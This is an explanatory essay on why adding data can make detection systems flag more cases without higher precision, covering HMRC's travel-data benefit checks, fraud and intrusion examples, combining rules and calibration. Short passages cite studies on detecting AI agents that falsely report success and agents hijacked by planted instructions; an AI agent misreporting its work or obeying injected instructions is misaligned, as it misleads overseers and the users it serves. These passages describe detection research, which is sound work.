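# Why adding data can make a detection system flag more cases without flagging them more accurately

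## What detection systems do and how their errors are counted

A detection system checks a large number of cases and flags a small share of them for someone to examine. Banks use them to find suspicious payments, online platforms to find posts that break their rules, hospitals to find possible tumours, and software companies to find bugs and intruders. Organisations often give these systems more data to make them more accurate, which sometimes works but sometimes only makes them flag more cases.

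A recent British case contains some of each. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, and it loses money when parents move abroad and keep collecting it. Its own records seldom showed who had left, so it began matching claimants against travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public auditor, gives the results. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. It investigated 4,183 of these matches and found 2,245 claimants ineligible, or 54%. In the wider rollout from August 2025, it investigated 23,794 matches and had confirmed 9,010 as ineligible by April 2026, or 38%.

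Three other things had changed besides the scale. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area now got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, compared with six pages in the pilot, so proving their eligibility took more work. HMRC had also dropped an initial check of payroll records because it judged the check too difficult for its temporary staff. In the pilot, that check had removed 13% of the matches, on evidence that the parent still had a job in Britain. Without it, HMRC stopped payments to people who had cancelled a trip, or flown out and come home by ferry. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who lost his benefit over a five-day holiday in Vienna. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly out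 and return over the land border, 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry turned out to be eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

The fall from 54% to 38% probably partly reflects a change in procedure. Partway through the rollout, HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably cleared some people whom the pilot would have rejected. The travel data almost certainly gave HMRC a better list than its older records had, because they exposed thousands of ineligible claims that it had no good way to find. But between the pilot and the rollout, the list grew and a smaller share of it was right. HMRC also cannot tell from enquiries into flagged claimants how many emigrants the matching missed.

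### The terms, and one example in full

A *source* is any separate input that a detection system uses. HMRC's pilot had two, the travel records and the payroll records. The system uses its sources to calculate a *score* for each case, and it flags the case if the score reaches a *threshold*. HMRC's score was the number of weeks a claimant seemed to have been away, and the threshold was 12. A system's *flagged set* is all the cases it puts forward for review or action.

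A recommender is a system that proposes candidates for action, such as leads for a detective or targets for an air force. It makes the same errors as a detection system when it proposes a wrong candidate or leaves out a right one. Its operator usually fixes the length of the list instead of a score threshold, but listing the top 100 candidates also sets a threshold at the hundredth candidate's score.

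*Sensitivity*, which computer scientists also call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent or healthy cases that it flags. *Precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true. HMRC's 54% and 38% are precisions. The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that are true, and improving the detector does not change it.

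Suppose a bank examines 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, with a system whose sensitivity is 90% and whose false-positive rate is 1%. The system flags 90 of the frauds and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest payments, which comes to 9,999. The flagged set holds 10,089 payments, 90 of them frauds, so the precision is 0.9%. A reviewer has to open about 112 flagged payments to find one fraud. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

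precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Low precision results mostly from a low base rate, *b*. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a paper on AI-made images, uses the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate but assumes that one item in a hundred is synthetic, which gives a precision of about 48%.

Accuracy, the most familiar summary figure, does not show this. The bank's system decides 99% of payments correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would decide 99.99% correctly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calls accuracy irrelevant to security work because it counts correct decisions about the many harmless events that nobody cares about. Erbacher also found researchers using the term "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some meant the share of innocent cases that a system flags, and others meant the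 share of flags that are false. The bank's false alarm rate is 1% by the first definition and 99.1% by the second.

The length of the list also doesn't show how common fraud is. The bank flags about 1% of its payments, a hundred times the true share of fraud. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that in content moderation generally, false positives distort the measured total far more than misses do when violations are rare. But it reports that experts who check its system's false positives mostly find borderline posts and seldom harmless ones, so a false flag may still have some value to a reviewer.

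### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a single security officer, where the computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

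If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, the officer gets two true alarms and about one false one a day, a precision of roughly 66%. If it misses 30% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, precision only drops to about 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2% even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

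A longer version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best of the detectors that search for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that results from simulated traffic would apply to real networks.

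Axelsson's formula is beyond dispute, but his conclusion rests on inputs that he admits are guesses, and it depends on the unit one counts. An intruder who spends weeks inside a network under a stolen identity touches far more than ten records, which raises the base rate. Axelsson also had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he borrowed from studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If a missed attack does a thousand times more damage than a false alarm, reading 50 false alarms to find one attack is worthwhile, provided that the security officer keeps reading them.

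Erbacher estimates that false-positive rates improved at most about tenfold in the two decades after Axelsson wrote, while the volume of data grew by more than that. In Erbacher's example, a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of the data packets in an inbound flow of 2.5 terabytes a day (a 2011 figure). If each analyst cleared 12 alerts an hour, reviewing them all would take almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Inspecting traffic packet by packet is the worst case, and Erbacher grants that whole sessions are less of a problem, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of staffing needs.

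### Three meanings of adding data

Giving a detection system more data can mean having it examine more cases. For example, a bank might start screening payments from another region, or HMRC might go from checking a sample to checking the whole register. If the new cases resemble the old ones, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same and the number of flagged cases grows in proportion. Precision also stays the same if true cases are equally common among the new ones. They are often less common, because organisations tend to start where they expect the most trouble. Axelsson similarly expected precision in computer security to get worse, because faster machines write more log records and attacks are unlikely to increase as fast.

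Adding data can also mean consulting more sources about each case. A new source may lengthen or shorten the list of flagged cases, depending on the rule that combines it with the others. HMRC's payroll check shortened the list. The ferry and Channel Tunnel records that HMRC added when it relaunched the scheme in March 2026 very likely did too, since they can show that someone who flew out came home. The five-year search gave HMRC more material on the same claimants but was less helpful, because it brought in old absences, some from before the child in question was born.

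HMRC also restored the payroll check in the relaunch. Marks reported that by late July 2026, almost half of the roughly 650 cases HMRC had closed were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This is encouraging but early, because most of the roughly 4,100 new enquiries were still open. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November 2025 to around 40%, because eligible claimants were cleared sooner.

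An organisation may also run more detectors or checks on each case, any of which can raise an alarm. Erbacher cites a security exercise in which 11 participants used 75 distinct tools. Extra sources and extra detectors aren't sharply distinct, since one detector's output can serve as a source for another. In practice, it matters whether the addition feeds into a single score or can raise an alarm by itself.

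Adding training examples changes how a system turns its sources into a score, but this happens before anyone uses the system. The arithmetic here does not depend on how many training examples there were.

### More flags or sharper flags

Engineers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to check whether a system flags cases more accurately or just flags more of them. The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, both from 0 to 100%, with one point for each threshold. A threshold so high that the system flags nothing gives a point in the bottom left corner, and one so low that it flags everything gives a point in the top right. Flagging at random gives the diagonal between those corners. A useful detector's curve bows above the diagonal, towards the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be.

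Lowering the threshold moves a system along its curve, up and to the right. It catches more true cases and flags more innocent ones, and its power to tell them apart has not changed. A system becomes *sharper* when it moves to a higher curve, so that it catches more true cases at the same false-positive rate, or the same number at a lower one. For the bank the options might look like this:

| Change | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
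|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Lower threshold, same curve | 95% | 3% | 95 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| Higher curve | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Twice as many payments, only ten more frauds | 90% | 1% | 99 | 19,999 | 0.5% |

Axelsson gives a minimum test for any claim of improvement. The bank could raise its sensitivity to 95% with no new information by also flagging half of the remaining payments at random, but its false-positive rate would then be about 50%. On the plot, randomly adding or dropping flags moves the system along straight lines from the old point to the two corners, where it flags every payment or none. A new system has to land above those lines to do better than random changes to the old one.

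A system can pass this test without reducing the share of false alarms among the cases it flags. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested whether AI models could spot false citations in scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 alone caught 83.7% of them and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. With access to three bibliographic databases, it caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged 47.8%, because it tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. Adding flags at random until the false-positive rate reached 47.8% would have caught only about 86% of the false citations, so the databases did supply real information. But if 2% of citations are false, which Kim and colleagues take as realistic for a conference, precision is about 4% with or without the databases.

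In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues paired GPT-5.1 with a rule-based checker. When using the checker was optional, the model caught 98.0% of false citations and wrongly flagged 47.0% of genuine ones. When the checker ran first and passed on only the citations it could not settle, the pair caught 97.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. If 2% of citations are false, changing how the same two components are combined raises precision from about 4% to about 34%. The researchers developed the checker alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

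Detectors are easier to compare when they flag the same number of cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases in which AI agents report success on a task they have failed. When each detector flagged 10% of all cases, a small trained detector caught 72% of these failures. The best LLM judge, a large language model asked to decide whether the agent's work was faulty, caught 13%. Flagging 10% of cases at random would catch 10% of the failures.

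A detector with a high ROC curve can still produce a list of flagged cases too full of false alerts to use, because the curve leaves out the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this point through the older statistical literature. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) give figures for it in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, which concerns AI agents that an attacker has taken over with planted instructions. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. With one session in fifty under attack, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations was repeated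 with a different share.

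## Theory: hits and false alarms when sources are combined

A system that checks each case against several sources needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. The simplest is the *OR rule*, which flags a case if any source raises an alarm. Many organisations follow it without having chosen it, because each new detector they install sends its alarms straight to the reviewers.

### The OR rule

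Suppose each source raises an alarm on a true case with probability *s* and on an innocent case with probability *f*. The OR rule misses a true case only if all *k* sources miss it. If the sources err independently of each other, the chance of that is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. An innocent case stays off the list only if all *k* sources are silent about it, which has probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For the combined system, then:

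sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Suppose the bank with 1,000,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, has weaker sources than before, each of which catches half of the frauds and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest payments. One source produces 50 true flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.5%. With ten such sources, sensitivity rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The bank gets about 100 true flags and 95,600 false ones, so precision falls to 0.1%.

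Precision falls because the number of new frauds each added source flags shrinks much faster than the number of new honest payments it flags. The second source adds 25 frauds to the list. The tenth adds about 0.1, since the first nine have caught nearly all the frauds, but it still adds about 9,100 honest payments.

The bank could keep the OR rule and make each source stricter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the arithmetic. To hold the combined false-positive rate at 1% with ten sources, the bank has to run each at 0.1%, or very slightly more if they are independent. Stricter sources catch fewer frauds, so the bank gains only if each source loses little sensitivity. In the paper's experiment, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair caught 48, and a third detector added nothing. The researchers did not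 make the detectors stricter as they added them, so a higher false-positive rate may partly explain the pair's two extra catches.

### Requiring several alarms

A system can instead count the alarms and flag a case only if there are enough of them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) treats this as the general form of voting among sensors. The OR rule requires one alarm, a majority rule requires half of the sources to raise one, and the AND rule requires all of them to. The bank's ten sources give these results:

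| Rule | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| At least 1 alarm of 10 (OR) | 99.9 | 95,608 | 0.1% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 98.9 | 4,266 | 2.3% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 94.5 | 114 | 45% |
| At least 4 of 10 | 82.8 | 2 | 98% |
| All 10 (AND) | 0.1 | 0 | almost 100% |

Requiring three alarms costs the bank about five frauds and removes 95,500 false flags. It uses exactly the same data as the OR rule.

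The OR rule does badly here because it ignores the sources that raise no alarm. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as often it turns up in true cases as in innocent ones. An alarm from one of the bank's sources has a likelihood ratio of 50% / 1%, or 50. No alarm has a ratio of 50% / 99%, or about 0.505. By Bayes' theorem, the bank should multiply the odds that a payment is fraudulent by each independent ratio. If one source raises an alarm and nine don't, the combined ratio is 50 × 0.505⁹, or about 0.11. A payment with exactly one alarm is therefore about one-ninth as likely to be fraudulent as a payment picked at random. About 91,300 of the OR rule's 95,600 false flags are such payments.

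When independent sources differ in quality, the best rule for combining them gives each one a weight, so an alarm counts for more if it comes from a source with high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) uses such a rule, the Chair-Varshney rule, to detect radio pulses. To apply it, an operator has to know the sensitivity and false-positive rate of every source, and few operators outside a laboratory do.

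The right number of alarms also depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. Böttcher and Felder, in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, work this out for tests that precede a prostate biopsy. One blood test catches 91% of cancers and wrongly flags 60% of healthy men. Another catches 51% and wrongly flags 22%. Suppose treating a healthy man does about a third as much harm as treating a sick man does good. If a patient's chance of cancer before testing is between 12% and 27%, the best policy is to act only if both tests are positive. Between 27% and 44%, it is best to use the first test alone, and between 44% and 63%, to act if either test is positive (the OR rule). Below 12%, none of the tests is worth doing. The OR rule therefore suits cases that are already suspicious, while mass screening, where true cases are rare, needs a stricter rule.

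### When sources make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the sources are independent, given whether a payment is honest or fraudulent. This means that among honest payments, a false alarm from one source does not make a false alarm from another more likely, and the same is true of misses among frauds. Böttcher and Felder also assume this, partly because manufacturers usually publish figures for one test at a time, but they warn that real results may be correlated. Sources that use the same address register, or that were trained on the same examples, will often be wrong about the same cases.

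The OR rule flags fewer cases when the sources' errors are correlated than when they are independent. The combined false-positive rate always lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, which for the bank means between 1% and 10%. The 9.6% for independent sources is close to the maximum. But sensitivity also falls when the sources miss the same cases. If the ten sources were copies of one another, the OR rule would give the same 50 true flags and 9,999 false ones as a single source.

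*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives a milder example, in which AI models reviewed work containing 150 known errors. One review found 56 errors, and a review by a different model found 64. If the reviews had been independent, together they would have found about 96, but they found 85 because 35 errors turned up in both. Two reviews by the first model together found only 64.

Correlated false alarms are much more damaging for rules that require several alarms. Suppose that one honest payment in a thousand has some oddity, such as a mistyped address, that sets off all ten sources at once. Each source still raises false alarms on 1% of honest payments, including these, and the sources otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two sources' false alarms is then only about 0.1. The OR rule's false flags fall slightly, from 95,600 to about 87,400, but the three-alarm rule's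 rise from 114 to about 1,080, and its precision falls from 45% to 8%. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds a similar contrast in mammography, where correlation between two tests has opposite effects depending on whether the second test can add women to the follow-up list or remove them from it.

Researchers have measured correlations well above 0.1 among LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into a number of effective votes:

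effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the result was nearly the same, 2.0 votes, when the models had to pick the better of two answers.

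Better models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each judged 91% to 93% of the items correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their errors overlapped much less with those of small open models. A panel that mixed strong and weak models had about twice as many effective votes as one with only strong models.

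However, the number of effective votes is a poor guide to whether a panel is worth having. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the mixed panel had more effective votes than the three strong models alone but was slightly less accurate.

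An operator with enough cases whose true status is known can learn what each pattern of alarms means without assuming that the sources are independent. Jain, Jónasson and colleagues (2021), in *A new combination testing methodology*, did this for rapid Covid antibody tests, whose results had an average correlation of 0.75. For each pattern of results, they worked out how many people with that pattern had antibodies. In one set of three tests, a positive result from one particular test was enough by itself to classify a person as positive, while a lone positive from either of the others was not. This rule caught 96.3% of the true cases with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. No simple rule (any, all or majority) with a false-positive rate below 2% caught more than 94.8%.

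Jain and colleagues scored the rule on the samples they used to build it, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. The method also needs far more data as sources are added. Three tests can give eight patterns of results, but ten can give 1,024, most of them too rare to learn from.

### Bonferroni's principle

Apart from correlation, a search can also go wrong by checking so many possibilities that some match by chance. *Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives the textbook treatment, a rule of thumb it calls Bonferroni's principle, after a theorem in statistics. The rule is to calculate, before searching data for a suspicious event, how often that event would occur if the data were random. If that number is much larger than the number of real instances one hopes to find, nearly everything the search finds will be a coincidence.

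They have in mind Total Information Awareness, an American programme set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to search credit card, hotel, travel and other records for terrorists. In their example, the police look for pairs of plotters who meet at hotels, so they flag any two people who were at the same hotel on two different days. The police have 1,000 days of records covering a billion people, each of whom spends one day in a hundred at one of 100,000 hotels.

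Suppose nobody is plotting and everyone picks hotels at random. The chance that two particular people both visit a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the chance that they both visit the same hotel that day is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The chance that this happens on two given days is 10⁻¹⁸. But there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days. Multiplying the three numbers gives 250,000 pairs of people who look like plotters. If there are also ten real pairs, the police have to investigate 25,000 innocent pairs for each real one.

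More days of records make this worse. With 2,000 days there are about two million pairs of days, four times as many as before, so the number of innocent pairs rises to about a million, while the number of real pairs stays at ten. Requiring a third meeting reduces the expected number of innocent pairs to about 0.08 with 1,000 days of records, and keeps it below one with 2,000 days.

But real travellers do not choose hotels at random. Married couples and colleagues on the same sales route repeatedly stay at the same hotels, so a rule that requires more meetings will still flag them. The random model therefore undercounts innocent pairs, and its error is greatest for the strictest rules.

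A rule that looks strict can also become lax as data accumulate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226. That figure corresponds to each attribute matching about one innocent person in 200, which gives the average person five matches. If the operators doubled the attributes to 2,000 and still required 15 matches, the average person would match ten and the system would flag roughly 83,000 people.

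Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *Can Total Information Awareness work*, argued against this kind of pessimism while the programme was still under debate. He imagined 1,000 coins, one of which is crooked and lands heads a quarter of the time instead of half. After 30 tosses of each coin, about 100 coins will have 11 heads or fewer, probably including the crooked one. After 300 tosses, picking the coins with 110 heads or fewer has a more than 99% chance of yielding only the crooked coin. With 300 million honest coins and 19 crooked ones, 300 tosses narrow the search to about 2,000 coins, and 600 tosses are likely to isolate the 19. He added that police are glad if one lead in a hundred is good. In the Washington sniper case of 2002, they received over 20,000 tips, of which seven were good.

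Piatetsky-Shapiro is right about coins, but his example differs from the hotel search. He raises the standard of proof as the data grow, from a shortfall of four heads to a shortfall of 40, while the hotel search requires two meetings however many days it covers. His conclusion holds only if the guilty behave differently again and again, and he concedes that no system could find a terrorist who does one slightly suspicious thing. Each observation must also add new evidence, as a new toss does, rather than repeat an old record.

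The hardest condition to meet is that no innocent person behaves persistently like a guilty one. If one person in 100,000 had an innocent reason to behave exactly as the terrorists do, a country of 300 million would contain 3,000 such people. They would stay on the list with the 19 terrorists however many observations were added, so precision could never exceed about 0.6%.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, extra data cannot harm someone who uses them properly. Specifically, he showed that an ideal decision maker never lowers her *expected utility* by looking at free information before she acts. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the idea in Frank Ramsey's unpublished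 notes, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

The proof is short. Let *h* stand for the possible states of the world, *a* for the available actions, *e* for the possible results of the observation and *u*(*a*, *h*) for the value of taking action *a* in state *h*. For each action and result, define

*g*(*e*, *a*) = Σₕ P(*h*) P(*e* | *h*) *u*(*a*, *h*)

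The term *g*(*e*, *a*) is the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is *e*. Someone who acts without looking at the result must choose one action for all results, so her highest possible expected utility is maxₐ Σₑ *g*(*e*, *a*). If she looks first, she can choose the best action for each result, and her expected utility is Σₑ maxₐ *g*(*e*, *a*). This is at least as large, because the best action for each result does at least as well there as any single action chosen for all results. It is strictly larger unless one action is best for every result.

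Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. If a government picks the best tax regime for each American state separately, total income is at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

The bank example illustrates the theorem. Suppose that opening a payment costs $10 and catching a fraud saves $5,000. With no sources, the bank should open nothing, because a random payment has a one in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent and checking it saves only 50 cents on average. With one source, the bank should open the flagged payments, which gains about $150,000 per million payments. With ten independent sources, the best policy is to open payments with at least three alarms, which gains about $470,000. If the bank instead applies the OR rule to the same ten sources, it loses about $458,000, so it would do better using only one of them.

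The theorem guarantees nothing about precision. If catching a fraud saved $50,000, the best rule would require only two alarms, and the bank would be right to accept a list 20 times as long with a precision of 2.3%. The theorem also concerns what the decision maker expects, given her own beliefs. An individual result can mislead her, and if she misjudges how reliable her sources are, she may do worse on average too.

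The theorem also assumes that the information is free and takes no time to read, and that observing something does not change it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives an example of a test that breaks the second condition, from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision maker must also have precise probabilities. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise.

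She must also know exactly what she has observed. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which a person can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she can tell that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on an even number and loses. She bets wrongly at every other position too, so she would have done better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of her evidence, but the example shows how a systematic error in reading a source can make free information harmful.

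The assumptions about the decision maker matter most for detection systems. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the argument requires her to be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly. If she suspects she will not, refusing free information can be rational. Neth also notes that the argument fails when one person decides what someone else should learn, as Good showed in 1974. A manager who connects another database to a detection system is in that position. She may know the database is informative and still have good reason to doubt that the system will use it well.

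An ideal user could always ignore a useless source. So if adding free, unfalsified data makes a system's decisions worse, the system is combining the data badly with the information it already has. Two errors in combining data are especially common.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 1% of the people in a database are guilty and that a tip with a likelihood ratio of 3 comes in about someone in the database. The tip raises the odds that this person is guilty from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Three other databases then copy the tip. A system that treats the four records as independent multiplies the original odds by 3 four times, or by 81, and reaches a probability of 45%. If the four records came from two independent tips, each recorded twice, the right factor would be 9 and the probability about 8%.

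This fault makes a system confident as well as wrong, because each copy seems to confirm the others. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of sets of AI answers. In up to 28% of the comparisons, they found a significant difference when they treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each item once.

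Discounting repeated votes corrects the confidence but can't supply the missing evidence. Kohli tried established methods for weighting judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues built a procedure that uses a small set of trusted examples to choose among several voting rules, including ones that allow for shared errors. On eight outside datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time.

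### Sources that can only incriminate

The other fault is to let a source raise suspicion but never lower it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on Bayesian reasoning, explains that this must be a mistake because nobody can plan a search for evidence that will, on average, make them more confident of a particular conclusion. If an alarm raises the probability of fraud, the absence of an alarm must lower it, and the two changes must balance once each is weighted by how often it occurs. For one of the bank's sources, an alarm raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.5%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.005%, a much smaller change that happens 99 times as often.

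A system that counts alarms but ignores the sources that raise none breaks this balance, and average suspicion rises with every source it checks. If one of ten sources raises an alarm about a payment, the system multiplies the odds of fraud by 50 when it should multiply them by 0.11, an overstatement of more than 450 times. HMRC's flight records had a similar defect because they could not clear a parent who came home by ferry. GPT-5.1 made the same mistake in Kim and colleagues' experiment when it flagged a citation because one database had no record of it.

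Ignoring a source's silence does little harm when the source rarely flags anything. Suppose each of the bank's ten sources looked for a different rare type of fraud, caught 1% of all frauds and raised a false alarm on one honest payment in 10,000. Silence from such a source would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so it would be almost no evidence that a payment was honest. One source would give 1 true flag and 100 false ones. Ten sources under the OR rule would give about 10 true flags and 1,000 false ones, so precision would stay at about 1%. The OR rule is therefore reasonable for specialised detectors that each look for something different. It does the most harm when many general detectors examine the same cases for the same thing.

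## Why the same threshold can let more cases through

Operators usually choose a threshold based on how many cases it flags and how many of those turn out to be true. They then tend to leave it alone while other things change. *Threshold drift* is a change in how many cases an unchanged threshold lets through. Reviewers' standards can also drift, but this is harder to measure than drift in the scores or the cases.

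### Adding sources to a points system

Suppose the bank gives a payment one point for each source that finds something odd about it, and flags payments with two points or more. Each source gives a point to 2% of honest payments and 20% of frauds, independently of the other sources. With *k* sources, the share of honest payments that the bank flags is

1 − 0.98ᵏ − *k* × 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ⁻¹

The chance of a false flag is the chance of getting at least two points, or 1 minus the chances of getting none and exactly one. It is 0.38% with 5 sources and 6.0% with 20. Four times as many sources produce almost 16 times as many false flags because any pair of sources can supply the two points, and the number of pairs rises from 10 to 190.

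For the bank's million payments, the results are:

| Sources and threshold | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sources, 2 points | 26 | 3,842 | 0.7% |
| 20 sources, 2 points | 93 | 59,893 | 0.2% |
| 20 sources, 3 points | 79 | 7,068 | 1.1% |
| 20 sources, 4 points | 59 | 600 | 8.9% |

The 15 new sources are useful. If the bank raises the threshold to four points, it catches more than twice as many frauds as it did with five sources, with fewer than a sixth as many false alarms. If it leaves the threshold at two, it flags 15 times as many cases and may wrongly conclude that the new data are bad.

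Dividing the points by the number of sources doesn't solve the problem. Two points out of five is 40%, and 40% of 20 sources is eight points, which only about 3% of frauds would reach.

The number of sources can also differ between cases. A bank has more records on a customer of 20 years than on one who joined last week, so a two-point threshold is easier to reach for the long-standing customer even if the bank never adds a source.

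### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if people can read it as a probability. Of the payments that a calibrated model scores at 10%, about 10% are fraudulent.

A threshold on a calibrated probability means the same thing after the bank adds sources. If opening a payment still costs $10 and catching a fraud still saves $5,000, the bank should open every payment whose probability of fraud is above 10/5,000, or 0.2%, whether that probability comes from five sources or 20. The list may still get longer, but the expected saving from each added payment is more than the $10 it costs to open.

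Calibration is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would make them wrong but leave its ROC curve unchanged, because the payments would stay in the same order. A model that gave every payment a probability of one in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated for this bank but couldn't distinguish the payments it should flag from the rest.

### Correcting for a new base rate

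A model's probabilities also depend on the base rate in its training examples. Developers often train fraud models on a set that is half fraudulent, since a realistic set would contain too few frauds to learn from. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. If the model gives a probability *p*, the base rate in training was *b* and the real base rate is *b*′, then:

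corrected probability = *p*(*b*′/*b*) / [*p*(*b*′/*b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*′)/(1 − *b*)]

The formula multiplies the probability of fraud by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, does the same for the probability of honesty, and rescales the two so that they add up to one.

Suppose the bank's model was trained on payments of which half were fraudulent, and it scores a payment at 99%. The real base rate is one in 10,000, so *b*′/*b* is 0.0002 and (1 − *b*′)/(1 − *b*) is 1.9998. The corrected probability is 0.000198 / (0.000198 + 0.019998), or about 1%. A payment scored at 50% is no more likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random. To open payments with a real probability above 0.2%, the bank should set the threshold on the model's uncorrected score at about 95.2%. If the bank then takes on a region with so little fraud that the overall base rate halves, the right threshold rises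 to about 97.6%.

The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold. It assumes that frauds and honest payments in the new population each look like their counterparts in the training set, and that only the proportion of fraud has changed.

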